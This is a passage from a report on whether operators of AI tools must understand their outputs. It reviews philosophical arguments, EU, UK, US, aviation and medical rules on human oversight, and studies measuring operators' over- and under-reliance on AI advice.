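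*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that an explanation can be useful even if it only approximates the model. It may give doctors a better working knowledge of the system, improve the combined accuracy of doctor and tool, and help doctors justify their decisions. Experiments can settle the claim about accuracy. The claim about justification is harder to accept, because an approximate reason given to a patient may have played no part in the output. The doctor would do better to cite facts about the patient that support the decision, whether or not the tool used them.

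### Are people any less opaque?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. A loan officer may form an opinion in the first few seconds and favour a well-groomed applicant over an unshaven one, then sincerely give other reasons. Nobody asks for a record of the officer's brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they object to demands for details of a system's inner workings when no human could meet the same demand. They think the House of Lords committee's rule on neural networks makes such a demand.

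Zerilli and colleagues draw their proposal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three levels of explaining behaviour. The physical level concerns matter and forces, the design level concerns how parts work together, and the intentional level concerns beliefs and desires. For example, we can explain why Mary stays at home on Saturday by saying that she is saving for a house and overspent last week, without mentioning her neurons. Judges and officials also justify their decisions at the intentional level, and Zerilli and colleagues think AI systems should provide something similar, such as the factors that most influenced a result.

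Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard that demands more explanation for software's decisions than for people's. Their example is the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The plane's flight software relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. One could say that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down, but this would omit the design fault. Engineers can often explain software's decisions by its design, but nobody can yet explain most human decisions in this way. People also choose how to design software, so they bear more responsibility for what it does than for what another person decides.

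The example shows why investigators need design details. The pilots instead needed to know that the software could push the nose down and how to stop it, but Boeing had left the system out of their manual.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some networks have no intentional level to describe. A network that recognises dogs may depend on a complicated arithmetic combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. If so, an operator cannot get a faithful explanation in terms of reasons, and the organisation must either rely on other evidence or not use the network.

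Vojko Strahovnik, in another chapter of *Beyond Algorithms*, accepts that people and machines should meet the same standard but thinks sceptics underrate people. Many considerations shape a judgement without coming to mind at the time, and a person can state some of them when questioned, so the reasons people give afterwards are not all invented. On this view, an AI system should be able to answer questions about a case, even if it cannot give a complete account. Strahovnik suggests letting an opaque system propose decisions and checking them with explainable methods. When the two disagree, people could investigate or follow the explainable method.

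When an opaque model and a readable one disagree, investigating the case seems better than automatically preferring the readable model. In the donor-kidney study, cases that only one of two readable models certified were harder for every model, and disagreement between an opaque and a readable model may also indicate a hard case. Automatically preferring the readable model could therefore reduce accuracy where patients most need it.

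A tool's blind spot can affect far more patients than a radiologist's, because it is repeated in every hospital that buys the tool. This justifies testing a tool more strictly than a new member of staff, although it doesn't show that the tool must explain each output.

### What would decide the question in a given setting

The answer depends first on whether tests can show that the system is reliable in the cases an operator will meet, and whether anyone would notice if its reliability declined. It also depends on whether the operator can judge an explanation in the time available, and whether anyone is entitled to one.

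| Setting | Can tests establish reliability? | Can the operator judge a reason in time? | Case for explaining each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting scans into reading order | Yes, because most scans later get a diagnosis | Yes, but a reader will examine the scan anyway | Weak |
| Ruling out a bleed before giving a clot-dissolving drug | For common bleeds, but less so for rare ones | Often, by looking again at part of the scan | Moderate, if the explanation is faithful |
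| Firing at an incoming missile | Only partly, because real attacks are few | Rarely | Weak during an attack |
| Refusing a loan | Only partly, because lenders never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid | Yes | Strong, because the applicant can dispute the reason |

Whether reliability is enough also depends on how much the system does alone. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. This is compatible with Wood's point that nobody reads explanations from an unsupervised system, which means that an organisation cannot make up for weak testing by adding explanations to such a system.

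If a readable model is about as accurate as the opaque one, the organisation can use the readable model and avoid most of the dispute. If it is less accurate, the organisation should compare how well operators perform with each model, especially on cases where the model is wrong. A hospital can run that comparison on old scans with confirmed diagnoses before any patient depends on the result.

Air defence is the hardest case in the table because crews may have neither a proven system nor time to consider explanations of its decisions. Better explanations would not give them that time, but commanders can still limit what the system may do, for example by allowing automatic fire only when no friendly aircraft are in the area.

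## What do laws and official rules require?

Few official texts require a system to explain every output to the person using it. Most require that users be told the tool's purpose and operating limits and have the power to overrule it, which is closer to what the hospital's readers need. The texts differ on who must provide this and whether anyone outside the organisation can check.

### The EU AI Act

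The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, goes into the most detail. Its rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, lending, hiring and the courts. Under the Act, the scan tool's supplier is its "provider", the hospital is its "deployer", and the person reading the scans is one of the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". The Act also defines "operator", but differently from this report. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the word covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors.

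*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply clear and complete instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. "When appropriate", the instructions must also cover how well the system performs on particular groups of people.

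If the scan tool's supplier knows that the tool is much less accurate on portable scans but gives the hospital only the overall accuracy, the supplier breaks this rule. If the supplier never measured portable scans separately, a violation is harder to prove, because a regulator would have to show that the drop in accuracy was foreseeable.

Article 13 does not clearly require an explanation of each output. The instructions must describe the system's ability to help explain its output, but only "where applicable", which seems to allow for systems without that ability.

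*Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things. The article prescribes no tests, so the right-hand column suggests how an inspector could check each one.

| What overseers must be able to do | With the scan tool | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour | Know that it misses thin bleeds, and notice a sudden run of false flags | Ask readers to predict its output on new scans |
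| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a flag can sway their own reading | Difficult, because a reader can know about the bias and still follow a wrong flag |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of bleeding | Ask readers what the score means |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Dismiss a flag on a calcium deposit | Include wrong outputs in a test and count how many readers reject |
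| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Switch the tool off and go back to an unsorted worklist | Hold a drill |

Article 14 requires the provider to make all this possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it does not require any particular reader to understand the tool. The duty on automation bias is especially weak because it requires only that people remain aware of the bias, not that they resist it.

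Article 14 is much more concrete about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which an inspector can check from the records. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

*Article 26* requires the hospital, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The hospital must also monitor the tool, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that following the instructions could endanger patients.

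Together, Articles 14 and 26 cover much of the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. But neither mentions how much time an overseer needs for each case, or protects someone who rejects an output for good reason. The "support" required by Article 26 could include enough time, but the article also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A hospital that trains its readers well and then gives them too many scans might therefore dispute that it has broken the law.

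### What changed in 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postpones Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act without changing their wording. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The reasons given are that technical standards were late and that countries were slow to set up enforcement authorities.

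Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a supplier sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A private hospital could therefore buy the scan tool in 2029 without Articles 13, 14 and 26 applying to it. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining a network counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

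The amendment also lets the Commission limit some requirements for products where other EU law gives at least equal protection, and gives it until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. It can limit Articles 13 and 14, so the scan tool supplier's obligations might eventually come mainly from medical device law. The amendment does not let it limit Article 26, so the hospital would still need competent readers with the authority to overrule the tool.

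The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies, and it covers systems of every risk level. From February 2025, it required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy among staff who use AI. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains that providers and deployers must now instead take measures to "support the development" of literacy. Under the new text, they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

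This makes the duty easier to meet. An inspector could once have asked whether the hospital's readers knew enough. The test is now whether the hospital took suitable measures, so a course that taught the readers little might pass. Article 26 still requires the stronger standard of "necessary competence", but only for high-risk systems and only once that article applies.

Official guidance on these duties is still incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on what providers and deployers must then do. The draft is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the draft, the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a company cannot avoid high-risk status by putting a person in charge of the final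 decision, because human oversight is a condition of complying with the rules.

Technical standards will probably affect suppliers' daily work more than the Act's general wording. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers. The first such standard for high-risk AI, announced in October 2026, concerns quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. DIN says it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, so it may be less useful to a hospital deciding how to train its readers.

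In November the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters because the standard on oversight may largely determine what "properly understand" means in practice.

Once the duties apply, national authorities will enforce them. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the amended Act, puts the maximum fine for most breaches at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. People affected by decisions based on Annex III systems will also be able to obtain an explanation. That should give a lender a practical reason to make sure its loan officers understand the tool, because someone will have to explain the decision to the rejected applicant.

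### British and American defence policy

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army would not break Article 13 by buying an air defence system that its crews do not understand. The exclusion covers only these uses, so the Act could still apply to a military image-recognition program if a factory also used it. The main AI-specific rules for soldiers are those that defence ministries write for themselves.

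The UK adopted five principles in 2022, one of which is "Understanding". It requires that "relevant individuals" have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to achieve this understanding. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, turns the principles into instructions for staff.

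In paragraphs 59 to 65, the ministry accepts that it can be difficult or impossible to explain in human terms how a network reached a particular decision. It says that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems", and so relies heavily on testing. Staff can still measure how a system performs, estimate its overall risk and decide whether to use it.

The ministry still expects operators to have some understanding of the system. Different groups need different kinds of understanding, and project teams have to work out what each group must understand to use the system responsibly. If secrecy or a supplier's intellectual property prevents full disclosure, the team should find another way to give people enough understanding.

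JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. Teams must identify the groups and analyse their needs, but putting in place the means of meeting those needs is only recommended. Read alone, these paragraphs would let a team establish what a missile crew has to know without providing the means for the crew to know it, although the 2022 principle itself uses "must".

The firmest requirement for operators in JSP 936 is in the part on reliability. Teams must define the conditions for which they designed the system and tell operators about them. They must also analyse how the system could fail. If they cannot design a failure out, they must report the remaining risk to the "risk owner", the person who answers for that risk, but the paragraph that requires this does not mention operators. The crew might therefore not learn of a known weakness, as happened with the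 Patriot. Good training could prevent this, and JSP 936 makes a named person in each part of the ministry responsible for ensuring that staff who work with AI are suitably qualified.

Another recommendation is that when software advises an operator, teams should identify the operator's other sources of information and where those came from, to find out how much the AI influences the decision. For example, if an analyst's only evidence about a building is the same old record the software used, the analyst's agreement adds very little.

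The ministry calls JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state" in many respects, because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

The US Department of Defense adopted five principles for AI in February 2020. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. It also calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Like the British principle, it neither defines "appropriate" nor requires an explanation of each output.

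The January 2023 version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is more specific. It requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Senior officials must also approve some new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the directive exempts from this approval certain systems that crews supervise while defending a base or vehicle against a sudden attack, and air defence systems often fall into this category.

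It is uncertain how much weight the 2020 principles still carry. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed first and described moving too slowly as more dangerous than imperfect alignment. The principles are internal policy, so they constrain the department only as far as its leaders choose to apply them.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to basing rules on the operator's task. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes two kinds of explainability. One is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need to know how a system works or why it failed. The other, "operational explainability", is for the people using the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

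A company seeking approval would first decide which outputs need an explanation, then how much detail to give and when, depending on the user's needs and how urgent the situation is. The explanation should help the user judge whether the output is appropriate and indicate how reliable it is. The system should also monitor whether it is within its operating limits and alert the user if it is not, and users should be trained in how to respond.

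An air traffic controller might use a tool that suggests new headings for aircraft. If two aircraft will come too close in ten minutes, the controller has time to see which flight paths the tool compared and ask for more detail. If they will come too close in 40 seconds, the controller may need only the heading and a sign of how far to rely on it. EASA's approach allows for both cases, whereas a rule requiring a full explanation of every output would slow the controller down in the second.

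The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The AI Act affects aviation mostly indirectly, by requiring the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA already certifies aircraft, so it will be able to enforce such specifications through certification once they are binding.

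### Medicine

In 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) published six principles for AI in health, including one to ensure "transparency, explainability and intelligibility". WHO says AI should be understandable to developers, users and regulators, and explainable as far as possible, in a way that suits the person receiving the explanation. It also acknowledges that a fully explainable system may be less accurate. Hospitals can use the principle as a goal, but WHO cannot fine those that ignore it.

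In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published joint guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators want manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, and its logic when available. They also consider where and when the information appears, for example on the screen during use or only in a manual.

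Under an earlier set of joint principles, from 2021, developers should consider how the person and the AI perform together, not only how the model performs. Testing the two together could reveal a problem that a test of the software alone would miss, such as a reader who follows most of the software's wrong flags. Neither set of principles is binding, but regulators decide whether many devices can go on sale, so manufacturers have good reason to take both sets seriously.

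Under the 21st Century Cures Act, an American law passed in 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, so it does not need the FDA's approval. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. A program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline and patient facts behind the suggestion might qualify. The scan tool could not, however clear its explanations, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images.

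This law treats explanation as a partial substitute for official testing. A program can reach patients without the FDA reviewing its accuracy if a doctor can check its reasons, while an opaque program must go through the FDA. This is sensible if doctors check the reasons, but if they mostly skim them, patients are protected by neither a doctor's check nor an FDA review.

### Where the texts differ and who can enforce them

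| Text | What it asks for operators | Is an explanation of each output required? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Instructions on accuracy and limits, the ability to interpret and overrule the system, competence and authority | Not clearly | National authorities, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| JSP 936 (UK) | Understanding suited to the role, and knowledge of the operating limits | No | The ministry itself |
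| Traceability principle and Directive 3000.09 (US) | Appropriate understanding, and an interface that trained operators can readily understand | No | The department itself |
| EASA concept paper | Explanations suited to the task and its urgency, and warnings outside the operating limits | Only where the user needs one | Nobody yet, but EASA could do so through certification |
| WHO principle | Systems that users can understand | As far as possible | Nobody |
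| Device regulators' 2024 principles | Intended use, performance and limitations | Only when the device's logic is available | Not binding, but regulators can take them into account |
| 21st Century Cures Act (US) | The ability to review the basis for each recommendation | Yes, for exempt software | The FDA, by regulating the software as a device |

All of these texts accept that an operator does not need an engineer's understanding. They disagree most about how well an operator must understand individual outputs. British defence policy relies on testing when nobody can explain a decision, while the Cures Act exempts software from official review partly because a doctor can examine its reasons. One reason for the difference is that a doctor choosing a drug usually has more time than a missile crew.

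An enforceable requirement can still be hard to test. Inspectors can read the scan tool's instructions, try the stop button and count how many staff attended a course. A hospital could pass all three checks even if its readers accept every flag. Demands such as "properly understand" and "appropriate understanding" come closer to what protects patients, but none of these texts sets a score that an operator has to reach.

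Article 26 offers the clearest way to change this, because it requires deployers to assign people with the necessary competence. A national authority could ask the hospital for evidence that its readers can predict the tool's typical errors and reject wrong outputs without also rejecting correct ones. The Commission could recommend tests of these skills in its coming guidelines. JSP 936 already requires teams to set performance targets for the AI and show that it meets them. The ministry could extend this requirement to the crew and the system working together, with some friendly aircraft among the test cases.

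## How often do operators trust AI too much or too little, and how is it measured?

A hospital that wants to know how well its readers use the scan tool has to count how often they follow it when it is wrong and how often they reject its output when it is right. Trained staff make both mistakes. Published rates vary greatly, partly because researchers divide the number of similar mistakes by different totals.

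### Why people stop checking and why they stop listening

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on this in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They link automation bias to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, an operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a reader passes over a thin bleed on an unflagged scan. In an error of commission, an operator follows a wrong output, as when a reader reports a calcium deposit as blood because the tool outlined it.

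Parasuraman and Manzey give attention a central role. People watch an automated system less closely when manual tasks compete for their attention. The review found this in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not prevent it. A radiologist who would study a single scan carefully may therefore miss a thin bleed when 30 scans are waiting and the phone keeps ringing.

The habit of acting on alarms without checking them can develop within an hour. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 university students complete 100 ten-second trials. The students had to keep a drifting circle centred with a joystick while looking for people in photographs from a simulated drone, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. An automated aid announced danger or safety, and its alarms were right 70% of the time. The students acted on 29% of alarms without looking at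 the photographs in the first 25 trials, and on 54% in the last 25.

Students varied widely around that average. By the end, about 16 accepted more than nine alarms in ten without looking at the photographs. About as many accepted fewer than one in ten that way, because they either checked the photographs or ignored the alarm. Checking less seems to have helped overall. Joystick scores rose by nearly 30%, although practice probably explains part of that, and detection scores barely changed. Relying more on an imperfect aid can be sensible when attention is divided, at least if missing a threat loses only a few points.

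A run of correct advice makes checking seem pointless. The scan tool is right on 95% of standard scans, so there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that a reader's first 20 outputs are all correct and the reader has not yet seen what a wrong one looks like.

Checking also takes time. Suppose a careful check takes two minutes and always reveals any error. On standard scans, where 5% of outputs are wrong, finding each error would take 40 minutes on average. On portable scans, where 40% are wrong, it would take five. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes people as weighing the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake. For example, people take more care over an email to their boss than over judging the mood of a tweet. A reader who knows where the tool is weak can focus on checking the scans where the effort is likely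 to be worthwhile.

Visible errors lead people to trust AI too little. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists distrust after past errors among the causes of under-reliance, along with overconfidence in one's own ability and discomfort with machines. Researchers call the tendency to avoid a good system after seeing it fail "algorithm aversion." Because false flags are easier to notice than missed bleeds, a reader could come to trust the scan tool too little when it flags a bleed and too much when it doesn't.

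### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Asking operators how much they trust a system does not show whether they use it well. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a tool highly because it tends to agree with them.

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring behaviour instead, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). The operator judges a case alone, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. This produces two measures, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes out as fractions:

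- Relative AI reliance takes the cases in which the first judgement was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the operator switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance takes the cases in which the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the operator holds firm.

An operator who always chose correctly between their own judgement and the advice would score 1 on both. Suppose a reader goes through the 200 scans in this way and changes their mind only when the tool disagrees.

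| Who was right at first | Scans | What the reader did | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 150 | Kept the answer | 150 |
| Only the tool | 33 | Switched on 22 | 22 |
| Only the reader | 10 | Held firm on 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 7 | Kept the answer | 0 |
| Total | 200 | | 176 (88%) |

Relative AI reliance is 22/33, or 0.67, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. The reader's final score of 88% is higher than the 80% they scored alone but lower than the tool's 91.5%.

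This reader improved by eight percentage points but could barely tell good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the tool, they switched to its answer on 67% of the scans where it was right and on 60% of those where it was wrong. If they had settled the 43 disagreements at random, switching equally often overall, they would have been right on about 175 scans instead of 176.

Adding the two measures together shows this. Someone who switches to the AI's answer at random with probability *q* has a relative AI reliance of *q* and a relative self-reliance of 1 − *q*, so the sum is 1. A perfect reader would score 2, and this reader scores only 1.07. However, relative self-reliance was measured on just ten scans. The reader kept their own answer on four of them, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the hospital would need many more wrong outputs before it could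 judge an individual.

The choice of total can also make the same reader look careful or reckless:

| Mistakes as a share of | Wrong outputs followed | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All scans | 6 of 200 (3%) | 11 of 200 (5.5%) |
| All the tool's wrong outputs, or all its right ones | 13 of 17 (76%) | 11 of 183 (6%) |
| Scans where the reader and the tool first disagreed | 6 of 10 (60%) | 11 of 33 (33%) |

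The middle row counts every final answer that matches a wrong output as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view and found it in ten of the 22 studies they examined. Another ten used measures from Schemmer and colleagues, who object that the traditional view confuses following the AI with happening to agree with it. On seven of the 13 scans in the middle row, the reader was wrong before seeing the tool's output.

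### What experiments with trained staff found

An influential experiment from 2023 suggests that wrong advice can make radiologists much less accurate. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), which reviews the results, reports that the least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%.

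These figures don't show how many correct judgements the suggestions changed to wrong ones, because the radiologists might have misclassified some of those mammograms without any advice. Most hospitals would also not accept a system that is wrong on 12 of 40 cases. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

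A 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared people's answers before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. If those effects stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, the feedback would improve the whole group's average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about a quarter of the time, or about two-fifths of the time for students. An AI can therefore mislead people regularly and still improve their average accuracy.

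Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found smaller effects among 28 pathology staff, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did it again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the level of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires.

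In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, a participant who had been on the right side of the cutoff alone ended up on the wrong side with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues report this as an automation bias rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical research. The share of correct judgements that participants abandoned was higher, because the 560 estimates include cases in which the participant was wrong to begin with. They also include cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Calculated in the same way, the rate for the imaginary scan reader is only 3%, although that reader gave way to the AI on six of the ten scans where only the reader was right.

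The AI also led participants to correct 29 wrong estimates. It therefore moved more estimates across the 25% line in the wrong direction than in the right one, which is less surprising given that it made substantial errors on about half of the images. The average error still fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with one. This is possible because an estimate can move closer to the truth without crossing the line.

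Nobody repeated the task without AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and a participant might well give a different answer after two weeks anyway. Some of the 38 reversals may therefore be ordinary inconsistency, and the experiment cannot show how many.

Participants had only ten seconds for half of the images. Reversals were equally common with and without the time limit (19 each), but estimates made under the limit were less accurate, off by 27.8 points on average compared with 19.4. Participants also gave the AI's figure more weight when time was limited. More experienced participants relied on it somewhat less. Those who felt more confident in their AI-assisted answers tended to rely on it more, so an operator's confidence is a poor sign that they have checked the advice.

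The same people also often ignored the AI. In an earlier report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) note that participants mostly rejected advice that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the advice was right.

Under-reliance may also explain the results of a trial with a language model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then a leading model, as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without GPT-4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

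These doctors had access to a model that performed much better than they did, yet they gained almost nothing from it. The trial did not record both a first judgement and the model's advice for each case, so we cannot tell from it how often doctors rejected a right answer. The doctors wrote their own prompts, while the researchers used carefully refined ones, so some doctors may never have seen the answers that scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest training doctors to write better prompts or building ready-made ones into hospital software. If poor prompts were the main problem, persuading doctors to trust the model more would not have solved it.

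Military aircrew also showed some reluctance to rely on AI. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d’automatisation*, compared 37 student pilots with 37 operational pilots and navigators from French fighter squadrons. In a simulated mission to attack a ground target near friendly troops, each participant saw two conflicting images, one from a human controller on the ground and the other from an AI drone. A label gave the reliability of each source as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and participants had five seconds to choose.

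| Stated reliability | Students who chose the human | Operational aircrew who chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Equal | 60% | 71% |
| AI more reliable | 37% | 28% |

The figures are average shares of each participant's choices. Marchand and colleagues had expected the older, more experienced group to favour the AI when the AI and the human were equally reliable, but that group clearly favoured the human. The students leaned the same way, but not by enough to rule out chance. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant either (p = 0.08).

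Marchand and colleagues conclude that automation bias was absent. That is true of their task, but the task left out most of what causes the bias. The researchers matched the images so that each was equally likely to be chosen, and participants had no other evidence to ignore and no run of correct advice to make them complacent. Preferring a human when both sources are equally reliable also does not reduce accuracy. The result in the bottom row is more worrying, because participants chose the less reliable source about a third of the time.

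### When people and AI do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

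*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this comparison automatically, using AI agents to find new studies and extract their results. It estimates the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The two intervals overlap a good deal, so the higher figure is only weak evidence that combinations have become worse.

The 200 scans show how a person using a more accurate tool can do worse than the tool alone. The reader rejected the tool's advice on 11 scans where it was right. Even if they had kept their own answer on all ten scans where only they were right, they would have finished with 182 correct answers, one fewer than the tool alone. When a tool is much more accurate than its operator, most disagreements are the operator's mistake. The operator can then lose more correct answers by rejecting a moderate share of the tool's good advice than they would gain by overruling it every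 time only they are right.

The hospital should not conclude that it can do without the reader. Researchers know whether the reader or the tool was better because they have the right answers, but a hospital may not know which will be better for next month's patients. If half of the scans came from portable scanners, for example, the tool would be right less often than the reader. Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison also sets a high standard, because a combination can fall short of the AI alone and still be much better than what patients would otherwise get.

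Sánchez also reviews a Swedish breast screening trial of almost 106,000 women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two human readings, without more false alarms. The trial shows that operators who sometimes misjudge advice can still benefit from it. This doesn't contradict the meta-analysis, because the trial did not test the AI alone.

### What the measures leave out

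Raees and Papangelis find that researchers have not settled on what to measure. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance. Twenty used lay people, and seven used simulated AI. Most looked at isolated decisions, so they provide little evidence of how reliance changes as people get to know a system.

The experiments with radiologists, pathology staff and doctors partly answer the complaint about studies of lay people. Experience seems to reduce over-reliance without removing it, so results from beginners may exaggerate how often experts follow bad advice. They could also understate how often experts reject good advice, because experts have more confidence in their own judgement. But nobody can work out the size of either difference from studies that use different tasks and totals.

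A more basic limit, even with expert participants, is that nobody can infer reliance when the first judgement and the advice agree, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. The reader and the tool agreed on 157 of the 200 scans. On seven of those, the tool confirmed a mistake that the reader might have caught by looking again. Neither measure counts this as a failure, although false reassurance may be one of the tool's most dangerous effects.

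Asking people for a first judgement can also change what they do. In the apartment-price experiments, one harmful effect of seeing the formula disappeared when participants wrote down their own estimates first. In daily work, a person reading scans may open one that the tool has already outlined. A reader who has just committed to an answer may defend it more firmly than one who sees the outline first, so tests that ask for a first judgement could overstate relative self-reliance and understate relative AI reliance.

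Language models make the scoring harder. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the models' answers can be partly right or a matter of opinion. If a model correctly reports a bleed but puts it on the wrong side of the brain, a doctor who accepts the diagnosis and corrects the location has neither followed nor rejected the answer as a whole. Researchers could divide the answer into claims and score each one, but that would not help with questions that have no agreed right answer, such as how to tell a family that a patient is dying.

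Raees and Papangelis would keep these measures but suggest a common framework based on cases where either the person's first judgement or the AI's advice was right, but not both, with added measures of things such as engagement and loss of skill. This seems sensible for a tool like the scan reader's, since patients usually get a diagnosis that shows who was right. Reporting the raw counts would help even more, because anyone could then calculate whichever rate they needed.

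### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy a system is. Most of this research treats calibrated trust, and the appropriate reliance that should follow from it, as the goal. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that this goal suits only some decisions.

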